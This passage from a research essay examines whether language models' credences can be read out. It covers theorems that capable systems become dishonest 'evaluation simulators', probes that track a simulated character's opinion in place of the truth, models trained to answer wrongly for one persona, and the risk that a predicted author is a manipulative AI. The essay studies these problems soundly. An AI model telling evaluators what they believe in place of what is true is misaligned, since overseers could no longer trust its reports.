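| The same specialist after noticing the signs, reasoning as the model does | 0 (but would state a probability of 29%) |
| Someone who knows whether the drug works | 0.29 |

If the author is the best specialist of the day, 0.95 is the model's credence that such a specialist would endorse the drug, not its credence that the drug works. On the measuring version of the proposal, the readout is then wrong by 0.66. On the constitutive version, the model's credence that the drug works is 0.95 by definition. This contradicts its forecast for the replication, so a defender would have to call the model incoherent even though both predictions are good. If the author knows the truth, the readout agrees with the forecast, provided that the network predicts what someone who knows the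 truth would say instead of imitating someone who claims to know it.

Reading the specialist's mean stated probability does not help here, because the model does not defer to the specialist about the drug. Including the missing evidence in the question would help, but the researcher does not know it exists. A general instruction to consider every irregularity in the tables might work, if the model then predicted a specialist who finds what the model has detected.

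The comparison with a replication is useful only if the replication's outcome depends strongly on whether the drug works. If the replication were so small that it would succeed only 31% of the time even with a working drug, a forecast of 0.3 would be consistent with a credence of 0.95. The model may also have no single credence in the drug. One part of the network might predict what specialists will say from what they have written, while another predicts results from how a trial looks, with nothing to reconcile the two.

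To check which kind of author a readout represents, a researcher could write several versions of an invented trial report, with irregularities ranging from glaring to faint, and read off the predicted specialist's answer for each. If the answer jumps to "yes" at about the point where human readers stop noticing the irregularities, while the forecast for a replication changes gradually, the readout follows what a human reader would notice.

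### Two theorems about feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the vault problem with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs whose nodes stand for facts, the system's answer and its reward, and whose arrows show what affects what. One diagram describes the world, and another describes the world as the system believes it to be.

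A truthful answer is one that is true. An honest answer gives the value that is most probable according to the system's own diagram and observations. A football referee who rules a player offside because of a linesman's mistaken report is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who overrules a correct report because he wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes. If a system can observe enough to settle a question and is capable enough to do so, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

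Honesty in this sense concerns a best guess, not a degree of belief. The honest answer is "no" whether the credence in the drug is 0.29 or 0.01. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition partly because chatbots mostly assert things in ordinary language. Their results therefore apply to which answer a system gives, not to a readout that returns a probability.

During training, an evaluator rewards the system if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. An evaluation simulator is a system that always answers with what the evaluator believes. A human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is a person rather than a panel or a machine.

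By Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable system is dishonest if its evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. A system is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation under consideration. In the proof, an optimal system gives the evaluator's verdict because matching it earns the reward. A system this capable has also learned how its environment works, so it does not believe the verdict when it is a learnable mistake. Mistakes that nobody could predict don't necessarily have this effect.

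The theorem assumes a single decision with a single reward. It also assumes that the best answer varies with the state of the world and that the answer does not influence anything else that affects the reward. Even then, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments, so there can be rare exceptions.

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. If the training method is indifferent between all systems that are robustly capable on the training situations, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. This generalizes the argument about the two reporters. Saying what is true and saying what the evaluator believes earn the same reward throughout training, and they lead to different answers only afterwards.

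Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't establish how likely dishonesty is. Real training methods tend to find some solutions more easily than others, though nobody can yet say whether that favours honesty. The theorem could also fail to apply to a method that inspected the system's internal activity as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that questions refer to those variables unambiguously. They add that the results also apply to systems that are not agents, such as the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues propose.

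### From training to prompting

Prompting does not train a model, so neither theorem applies to it directly. They are more relevant to post-training, where human raters reward the Assistant's answers. Raters who trust the celebrated trial will reward "yes". The same goes for Demski's truth-oriented training wherever the people who verify the answers can be wrong.

For a base model, the training text serves as the evaluator, because training rewards the network for giving a high probability to whatever the author wrote. A perfect predictor of a human author would therefore reproduce the author's mistakes wherever they are foreseeable. It would be odd to call the network dishonest for this, since its task is to predict the author.

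The ambiguity behind Theorem 5.2 also applies to prompts. This is why a record of correct textbook answers, however long, does not distinguish authors who weigh the evidence from authors who repeat the accepted view.

The limit on what developers can refer to does not carry over to prompts. In the framework of Friedl and colleagues, the reward cannot depend directly on a fact that the developers cannot observe, but a prompt can mention such a fact. For example, "The writer knows whether the trial data are genuine" refers to something the researcher does not know, and the network has learned from other text what the words mean. A network that responds to this meaning is not indifferent between the two kinds of author. The theorems do not settle whether real networks respond to it.

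### Alice and Bob

Experiments on networks have mostly examined the related question of whether the truth remains available inside a network while it writes as someone who is wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks that 25 + 41 = 76, and he takes the largest city in a region to be its capital. They trained 96 models, one for each pairing of eight base models with twelve sets of questions.

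The researchers then trained truth probes on the models' internal activity in Alice's contexts and applied them in Bob's. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between the scores for untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. The best probes scored 0.79, compared with an untruthful baseline of 0.53 and a truthful one of 0.87, so they recovered about 75% of the gap.

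These models, like the small arithmetic networks of Joshi and colleagues, can compute the right answer before giving a wrong one. The effect was clearest in the middle layers. In later layers, probes sometimes matched Bob's answer instead, which would make sense if a network first computes the right answer and then adjusts it to the speaker. This supports the worry about human simulation, because a network's prediction of what an author would say can leave out information that the network contains.

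The experiment by Mallen and colleagues also supports the proposal, since anyone who wanted the truth from these models could have asked for Alice's answer. But the researchers had created Alice by training the models on correct answers. In the drug case, no author in the training text states the truth, so there is no equivalent of Alice. It is not clear that a probe would do better there. Researchers would have to train it on claims whose truth people know, and specialists nearly always accept such claims when they are true and reject them when they are false, so the probe might learn to detect either truth or acceptance by specialists. Mallen and colleagues separated the truth from Bob's errors, which is easier than separating it from a consensus.

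### Probes that find a character's opinion

Labels would be unnecessary if beliefs had some property that a search could look for. The method of Burns and colleagues, which seeks a feature that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, relies on the idea that credences obey the laws of probability. For each question, it computes a score p⁺ for the text ending in "yes" and p⁻ for the text ending in "no", and it trains the probe to minimise

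(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero if the two scores add up to 1. The right-hand term is zero if one of them is 0, which stops the probe from scoring everything at 0.5.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that every yes-or-no property of the questions can meet this standard perfectly. For any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, setting p⁺ to h and p⁻ to 1 − h makes both terms zero. The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested which probes training finds.

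The experiments mainly used Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, and film reviews that were either positive or negative. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes tended to detect which word was there and did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. The researchers then introduced a character called Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and inserted at random a sentence giving her opinion of each review. The probes detected Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive, so a method meant to find the model's own belief had apparently found that of a simulated expert.

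In a subtler version, Alice never stated an opinion on the text in question. The prompt showed her sorting texts by topic. She sorted them correctly except for texts about companies, which she always got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the probes from the method of Burns and colleagues gave Alice's wrong answer about companies, although they differed from the others only in their random starting point. Two simpler kinds of probe mostly gave the right topic.

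Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the film experiment may be detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than tracking the opinion itself. Their wider argument, which does not depend on this detail, is that a model that predicts text well will represent the beliefs of many consistent people, so adding more consistency requirements would not single out the model's own beliefs.

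They also tried the Professor Smith paragraph from TruthfulQA before that test's questions. Probes on Chinchilla became more accurate, but they also improved with the same instructions and no professor, which suggests that the instructions mattered more than the character. In other models the differences were less systematic. Because the heading changes what a probe finds, a probe is not a fixed standard for checking a heading.

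Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with more methods and more realistic material in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Some of the methods used no labels, while others learned from easy examples, such as which of two numbers is larger. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to distinguish right from wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Methods seem more likely to find a feature instead of the truth when that feature stands out more in the network's activity.

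Another test used statements by politicians and other public figures, labeled for accuracy and for political leaning. The two sets of labels were uncorrelated. Nearly all the methods tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. These included a prompting method that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", as the assent ratio does. The only exceptions were combinations of many probes, and those failed on a similar test with offensive comments.

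The scores were also poor measures of degrees of belief. When the methods were applied to Llama 3.1 70B on a mixture of mathematics and political value judgements, the value judgements should have received middling scores, but every method gave them scores roughly as confident as those for the mathematics. In an online summary of the work, Canavan and colleagues explain that one method ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. They warn that such failures would go unnoticed in real use, because people use these methods when they have no answers to check against.

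### When a probe and an answer disagree

A probe that contradicts a model's answer does not necessarily reveal a hidden belief. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined such disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the models' direct answers with a probe's on general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK), and also took a weighted average of the two. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-J.

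| Questions | Direct answer | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues sort disagreements between the probe and the model's direct answer by how confident each is. In "confabulation", the model answers confidently and wrongly while the probe is uncertain. In "heterogeneity", the probe does better on some questions and the direct answer on others. In "deception", a term they use without implying intention, the probe is confidently right while the answer is confidently wrong. This was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Most disagreements came from uncertainty in either the probe or the answer.

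Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. The probes had also been trained on many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After GPT2-XL was trained on the same kind of examples, its direct answers were more accurate than the original model's probe on SciQ and CREAK, but not on BoolQ. So a probe's higher accuracy on a set of questions is weak evidence that the model has computed something its answers don't reflect.

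The drug case would belong to the rarest category, in which the predicted specialist gives a confident "yes" but whatever drives the forecast supports a fairly confident "no". The rarity of such cases in these experiments is only mildly reassuring, because the questions were about facts that people already know, where evidence should seldom conflict with informed opinion. It matters more for the proposal that averaging the answer and the probe often helped, since this means that neither contained everything the network could contribute, even on ordinary questions.

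### Is there anything to miss?

One could argue that this worry doesn't apply to base models. A base model learns only to predict text that people wrote, so everything in it serves to simulate people or groups of people, such as the editors of an encyclopedia. On this view, the model has no opinion of its own that a human simulation could leave out. The closest thing to one is a sort of pooled opinion, which the network forms from all the evidence in its training text and then adjusts for whoever is speaking. A settled point of view might appear only after post-training, and even then the model could play many other characters.

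One reply is that predicting what happens to people requires knowing more than their opinions. Suppose that in a story, a mother bakes cookies and the children say they will eat them in the kitchen, unaware that their father has already finished the cookies. A good model predicts that the children will find none, even though they expect some. The example supports this reply but doesn't settle the matter, because the narrator knows what the father did and has told the reader.

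Records of measurements make a better case, because a chemist who writes down a thermometer reading does not choose the number and may have expected a different one. To predict the reading well, a network needs some grasp of what determines temperatures, and the chemist's opinion is of limited use. The forecast of 0.3 for the replication is similar, because it draws on signs in the tables that no author has described and concerns an outcome that no author yet knows.

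Someone who holds that base models only simulate people can accept all this and still deny that the model believes anything. On this view, the network stores a lot of information about the world, some of it about chemistry and some about vampires, but has no speaker of its own to assert any of it. That is a dispute about the word "credence", much like the one Hofweber and colleagues raise. The practical problem remains, because a researcher who reads 0.95 from the specialist still hasn't learned about the 0.3.

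Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, provide some evidence that language models have belief-like states. They tested probes against the four criteria of Herrmann and Levinstein. In large models the probes were accurate, and pushing the network's activity along the directions the probes had found changed its behaviour reliably. Probes trained on varied subjects found a direction that worked across subjects, though coherence was only moderate. The drug case requires that these states sometimes differ from informed human opinion, which the results do not establish.

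Researchers could test this directly using fraudulent studies that were exposed only after a model's training text ends, with equally famous sound studies for comparison. For each study, they would measure the probability the model assigns to a reliable author endorsing the finding and the probability it assigns to a large replication succeeding. If only the replication probabilities separated the fraudulent studies from the sound ones, the model would have information that the reliable-author readout misses. If neither probability separated them, the model's predictions would add nothing to what specialists believed at the time, at least about these studies.

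## Authors who know more than any human, and asking about truth directly

A researcher can try to get credences that aren't limited to what humans believe by conditioning the model on an author who knows more than any person. This is roughly the purpose of Demski's truth-oriented author. Alternatively, the researcher can leave authors out and ask the model for the probability that a claim is true, treating its truth as a hidden cause of what authors write.

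### Describing an author nobody has met

A good prediction of what a human author would say can't go beyond what people know. A superhuman author wouldn't have this limit, but the training text contains nothing by one, so the model has to extrapolate, and nobody has a genuine sample to check the result against.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) analyses what such a description might select. It treats a language model as a predictor of whatever text its developers' collection methods would pick up, and compares those methods to a camera. A prompt supplies something the camera has recorded, and the predictor infers which states of the world would probably have produced it. A researcher can therefore condition on certain words appearing, but not directly on a fact. A heading that introduces an infallible author conditions on there being a page with that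 heading, and most such pages have a more ordinary explanation than an infallible author.

Suppose a page opens with the claim that its author has never been wrong, and suppose only four kinds of author write such an opening. The figures are invented.

| Possible author | Share of all pages | Chance of this opening | Weight after the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser or crank | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 62.5% |
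| Novelist | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 31% |
| Someone writing a prompt for an AI | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 6% |
| Someone who really is never wrong | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 | 0.006% |

Hubinger and colleagues think developers can probably deal with fiction by supplying more observations, such as a date, a web address and reviews from reliable sources. A different problem is that when the text looks like a prompt, the model may extend the prompt instead of answering it. They expect developers to solve this anyway, because a model that only extends prompts is of little use.

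They also gave GPT-3.5, a post-trained model from OpenAI, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It wrote an article that began by denying that any single solution exists. When they presented the title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, it wrote that the report contained a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the best the model could do or only text that claimed success. These were single samples, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

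Some questions escape the dilemma because an ordinary person knows the answer. Whoever fabricated the data in the famous drug trial knows the data are false, so a prompt can describe that insider rather than a superhuman. But insiders may lie, and a prompt written as a confession would itself imply that the fraud happened, since people rarely confess to frauds that didn't. Questions that nobody can answer yet, such as how life began, have no insiders.

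### When the likeliest author is another AI

Hubinger and colleagues argue that, as AI improves, asking a model for better text makes it more likely that the model will predict an AI author. They give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, which in 1990 was probably played by two top humans but by 2022 was probably played by a computer. They found a hint of this effect in GPT-3.5. When they added "This article was written by" to the end of an article it had written about AI, it continued with "an AI writer", though post-training may have encouraged that answer.

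An AI author who knew more than people would suit the proposal well if it were also honest. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the predicted author might be an AI that writes to manipulate its readers. Suppose a prompt announces a breakthrough, and the model assigns a probability of 1 in a million to people making it this year. If the model assigns 1 in 10,000 to there being a hidden AI that can fake any text and would fake this one, the odds are 100 to 1 that the AI wrote the announcement. Corroborating reports don't help, because the AI could fake those too. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning is unsafe for abilities beyond those of any conceivable human society. When the text is only a "yes" or "no" about a drug, the danger comes mainly from an extravagant description of the author, because the answer itself is not extraordinary.

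AI-written text in the training data weakens the second half of the dilemma because it includes examples of superhuman authors. Chess is a clear case, as is any other field where AI systems do better than people and the results are published. But the label "AI" also covers weak and dishonest systems, and much AI-written text repeats what people had already written, which makes common beliefs look better supported without adding evidence. The examples are also most trustworthy where people can check the answers, and researchers need a simulated author least in those cases.

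Removing AI-written text would restore the original dilemma, and it might not work. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if any of it remained, the model would no longer have reason to learn that its authors are always human. A powerful AI could also influence what people write.

### Beating every author by pooling them

A model can do better than the people it learned from, even if none of them is superhuman. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks on human chess games, leaving out players above a chosen rating. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500.

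They achieved this by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a program favours the most probable move. At a temperature of 1, the program draws moves in proportion to the network's probabilities, and near 0 it nearly always picks the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues prove that exact imitation at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best expert if each expert is equally likely to have supplied any given move. The imitator's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them.

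Picking the most probable move works like a majority vote. Weak players make different blunders, so a good move can collect more votes than any single bad one. In games by the network trained on the weakest players, the lower temperature raised the average estimated chance of winning per position from 37.8% to 39.95%, with large gains in a few positions. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed a rating of 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players choose more similar moves, so a vote removes fewer individual errors.

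The effect of shared errors can be calculated by comparing two cases. In both, each author answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly overall. In the first case, all errors are independent. In the second, a popular misconception affects a fifth of the questions, so each author is right 30% of the time on those and 67.5% of the time on the rest.

| Number of authors voting | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared misconceptions |
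|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 67% |
| 25 | 85% | 78% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

As more authors join, the vote's accuracy approaches 100% if their errors are independent, but levels off at 80% if they share misconceptions, because a large crowd nearly always gets the affected questions wrong. Researchers most need an ideal author for those questions.

A vote doesn't give a credence either. If three of five such authors say "yes" and their errors are independent, a reader who started at 0.5 should have a credence of 0.6. If 61 of 101 say "yes", the odds should be 1.5²¹, or about 5,000 to 1. Yet in both cases a randomly chosen author says "yes" with a probability of about 0.6, and a program that picks the most probable answer always prints "yes". The network would need to combine the authors' answers by Bayes' rule to get a credence, which requires estimating how many of them are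 independent.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied other ways of pooling knowledge. They trained language models on text about a web of invented facts, written by simulated experts. When 100 experts each knew a random fifth of the facts and made random errors about the rest, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly, again through a kind of vote.

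Even when people share misconceptions, a model can be more accurate than any of them if they write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues gave experts different fields, so that each knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts. With enough experts, the model was almost always right, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to their fields. Lawyers writing about law fit this pattern, but popular myths fit it less well because many people who repeat a myth have never studied the subject.

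The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, answering who governs a composer's birthplace might require one expert who knows where the composer was born and another who knows who governs that town. The model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact.

Detecting the fabricated trial is similar, since it requires combining a rule about digits with the numbers in a table. Pooling could therefore reach some conclusions that no author has drawn. However, Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme leaves out the discovery of new skills, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. These limits apply to pooling rather than to AI in general, since programs that learn chess by playing instead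 of imitating are far stronger than any person.

### Truth as a hidden variable

The mixture over authors explains a text by who wrote it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a system that must also explain the text by what is true. The core of this system, called the Scientist AI, is a Predictor that takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability.

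First, a program converts every document into two kinds of records. Fact records contain direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements. Nearly everything else becomes a record that source S asserted X, with the date and place. When the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, the program records only that the website made this claim, so the record is true even though the claim is false.

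The next step adds variables for what the records don't specify. Whenever a source asserts X, the possible explanations must include "X is true", and the Predictor must assign it a probability. A second network, the Explainer, proposes other explanations in ordinary language, such as that the source wanted to sell something. Each claim has its own truth variable, unlike in the experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, where one hidden truth bit covered a whole sequence.

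Training then moves the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is the set of n records, and P₀ is a prior over causal models of the world that puts more weight on models with short descriptions. The training objective must reach its minimum only when the Predictor matches this posterior, and it must not reward the Predictor for any effect its answers have on the world.

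After training, a user can ask whether X is true by using the form reserved for facts. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, contrasts this with asking whether somebody would say X, which gets the answer an ordinary language model would give. The Predictor must also treat its own published answers as interventions, as Ortega and colleagues recommend, so that it doesn't take them as new evidence about the past.

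### The goldfish that remembered

Take the false claim that goldfish forget everything within three seconds. Suppose 95 of 100 sources repeat it and 5 deny it. Ten of the sources have a reputation for reliability, and 7 of those repeat it. Three checked recordings also show goldfish responding to a feeding signal days after learning it. Each recording is 20 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, so together they lower the odds of the claim by a factor of 8,000. The figures are invented.

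A model that predicts what a random source would say gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. Conditioning on the source being reliable lowers this to 0.70. If the sources have never seen the recordings, the recordings don't change either probability.

The hidden-variable method needs an explanation of why the sources agree. One explanation is that each source investigates independently and is right 95% of the time. The other is that they all repeat one original story, which had a 60% chance of being right, and each source has a 5% chance of reversing it. Let c be the prior probability of copying, and let the claim have a prior probability of 0.5.

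If the sources investigated independently, 95 of them would almost never agree on something false. If they copied, their agreement adds nothing to the original story. After the sources, but before the recordings, the credence in the claim is therefore 1 − 0.4c. The recordings change it to

((1 − 0.4c) / 8,000) / ((1 − 0.4c) / 8,000 + 0.4c)

| Initial probability of copying | Credence before the recordings | Credence after the recordings |
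|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.0005 |

The method fails completely in the first row, where copying is impossible. The 95 sources outweigh the 5 by odds of 19⁹⁰ to 1, so three recordings make no practical difference. A 1% chance of copying is enough for the recordings to outweigh the 95 sources. With one recording and the same 1% chance, the credence would still be 0.93. The method therefore depends on good hypotheses about why people agree as well as on checked facts.

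In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio describes the same kind of inference. If many people say that the Earth is flat, the probability that it is flat need not rise, because a false belief shared within a group may explain their statements better.

A coherent model's prediction of an omniscient author's answer would also match the right-hand column. The risk was that a network would treat the description of such an author as evidence that an advertiser or a novelist wrote the text. Bengio and colleagues want to remove that ambiguity by giving questions about truth a distinct form throughout training.

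### What the proofs establish

Bengio and colleagues prove that as training continues, the share of users' questions on which a Predictor is overconfident relative to the posterior approaches zero. For a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor counts as overconfident if it gives a probability above 0.95 where the posterior is below 0.90, or below 0.05 where the posterior is above 0.10.

The proof assumes that, on the questions users ask, the gap between the Predictor and the posterior shrinks towards zero. Every failure involves a gap of more than 0.05, so the result follows almost immediately, and the difficulty lies in the assumption. A Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly may still be wrong about the world, because the posterior can be mistaken if the data are poor or the prior excludes the truth. Bengio and colleagues call an answer "honest" if it follows from the evidence and prior,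 without regard to its consequences.

A related argument covers uncertain claims. Given the records and the prior, "the probability that the drug works is between 0.2 and 0.3" is a definite mathematical statement, even though nobody knows whether the drug works. Bengio therefore wants the system to learn accurate intervals for such probabilities. The posterior usually can't be computed exactly, so the intervals have to allow for approximation error.

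The main theorem is about safety:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

A Predictor is dangerous if its use raises the risk of a specified harm above a set limit, even with a filter that blocks risky answers. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training losses. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were 1 in a million and C were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues assume that C is finite and argue informally that both numbers are small. They argue that causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that training never rewards a Predictor for coordinating them. The theorem does not bound the error in any single credence.

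### Who checks the facts?

Somebody has to decide which records count as facts. Bengio and colleagues limit facts to measurements, computations and proofs, but one of their examples is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which people inferred from measurements. Scholars who recorded such conclusions as facts in 1550 would have entered "The Sun orbits the Earth", and the system would have had to make its other explanations consistent with that.

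The fabricated trial shows why cautious labels matter. If the program labels the trial's tables as measurements, the Predictor has to treat the numbers as real, and the drug looks effective. If the program labels them as numbers stated in the trial report, it remains possible that someone made them up, and the irregularities can make that explanation more probable. The method could then return something like the 0.29 that the replication forecast implied.

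In his talk, Bengio answered this objection by proposing to use the factual form only where the people preparing the data are sure, and to secure the process that collects the data. Bengio and colleagues likewise treat scientific theories as assertions rather than facts, so the system does not have to accept the current consensus. They say a system should respond to possible labelling errors by expressing more uncertainty or declining to answer.

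This caution leaves few facts in the data outside mathematics and the natural sciences. For most historical and psychological claims, the data consist almost entirely of assertions. Requiring "X is true" as a possible explanation trains the Predictor on the factual form in these fields but does not supply the right answers.

### Truth or acceptance

A Predictor might learn that "X is true" means that informed people accept X. People write what they believe, so acceptance explains their assertions at least as well as truth does. Such a Predictor would be a human simulator, even though its answers would be phrased as statements about the world.

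Bengio and colleagues reply that facts give shorter explanations than acceptance does. A single fact about a chemical can explain laboratory readings, reports in several languages and the failure of rival theories, whereas acceptance needs a separate explanation in each community. Since the prior favours short descriptions, the posterior should favour the factual reading. They present this as an assumption that needs testing. Asked after his talk which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meanings of hidden variables would drift, which he said he could not completely rule out.

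The reply is persuasive where measurements often contradict opinion. Popular belief about goldfish explains what people write but not how the fish behave, so a good Predictor needs a variable for the fish. But it can also represent popular belief, and it still has to learn which of the two "X is true" refers to. People use those words for whatever they accept, and on questions with no measurements, both meanings may fit the data equally well. The Predictor may not favor the factual meaning in those cases, since Krestnikov's networks showed no general preference for correct solutions over a consistent false rule, although Krestnikov did not train them to infer hidden facts.

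Bengio offers a weaker guarantee in his talk. For claims that follow from the data, the worst outcome he expects is that the system confirms only what people could work out and answers "unknown" to the rest. It might fail to express some of its knowledge, but it would not confidently state a falsehood. That may be enough for a safety filter, which can block any action whose safety is uncertain. It is less helpful for reading credences, because a probability near 0.5 could reflect either real uncertainty or knowledge that the system has not expressed.

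Friedl and colleagues say that their impossibility results also cover the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues do not discuss those results, but their design would avoid part of the problem because an objective whose only minimum is the posterior distinguishes true answers from answers an evaluator would believe. However, they state that the objective must have this property without supplying a finished training method that achieves it. The people who label facts could also play the evaluator's role, since accurate training would reproduce their mistakes. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved the problem of latent knowledge, because a network might contain information that it cannot put into words.

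### Tests of the second method

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments. They propose testing a model on pairs of questions that are identical except that one asks whether X is true and the other asks whether someone asserted X. They also propose checking that answers about truth stay the same under translation and rewording. They also suggest training an existing language model further on the relabelled data, although their full design starts from an untrained network.

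Earlier experiments support parts of the idea. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model learned more from new definitions when they carried a tag that had marked accurate ones before, so networks can use labels that mark reliable text. In that experiment, though, the questions and answers showed which tag was reliable.

A harder test would adapt the experiment needed to follow up Krestnikov's results, in which most of the text shares an error that the measurements contradict. Researchers would mark the measurements as facts, then ask the network about shared errors that no measurement addresses directly. If its answers in the factual form moved towards the truth while its predictions of what sources say stayed the same, it would have learned to distinguish what is true from what is widely accepted. If both stayed with the majority, the factual form would have changed only the wording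 of the question.
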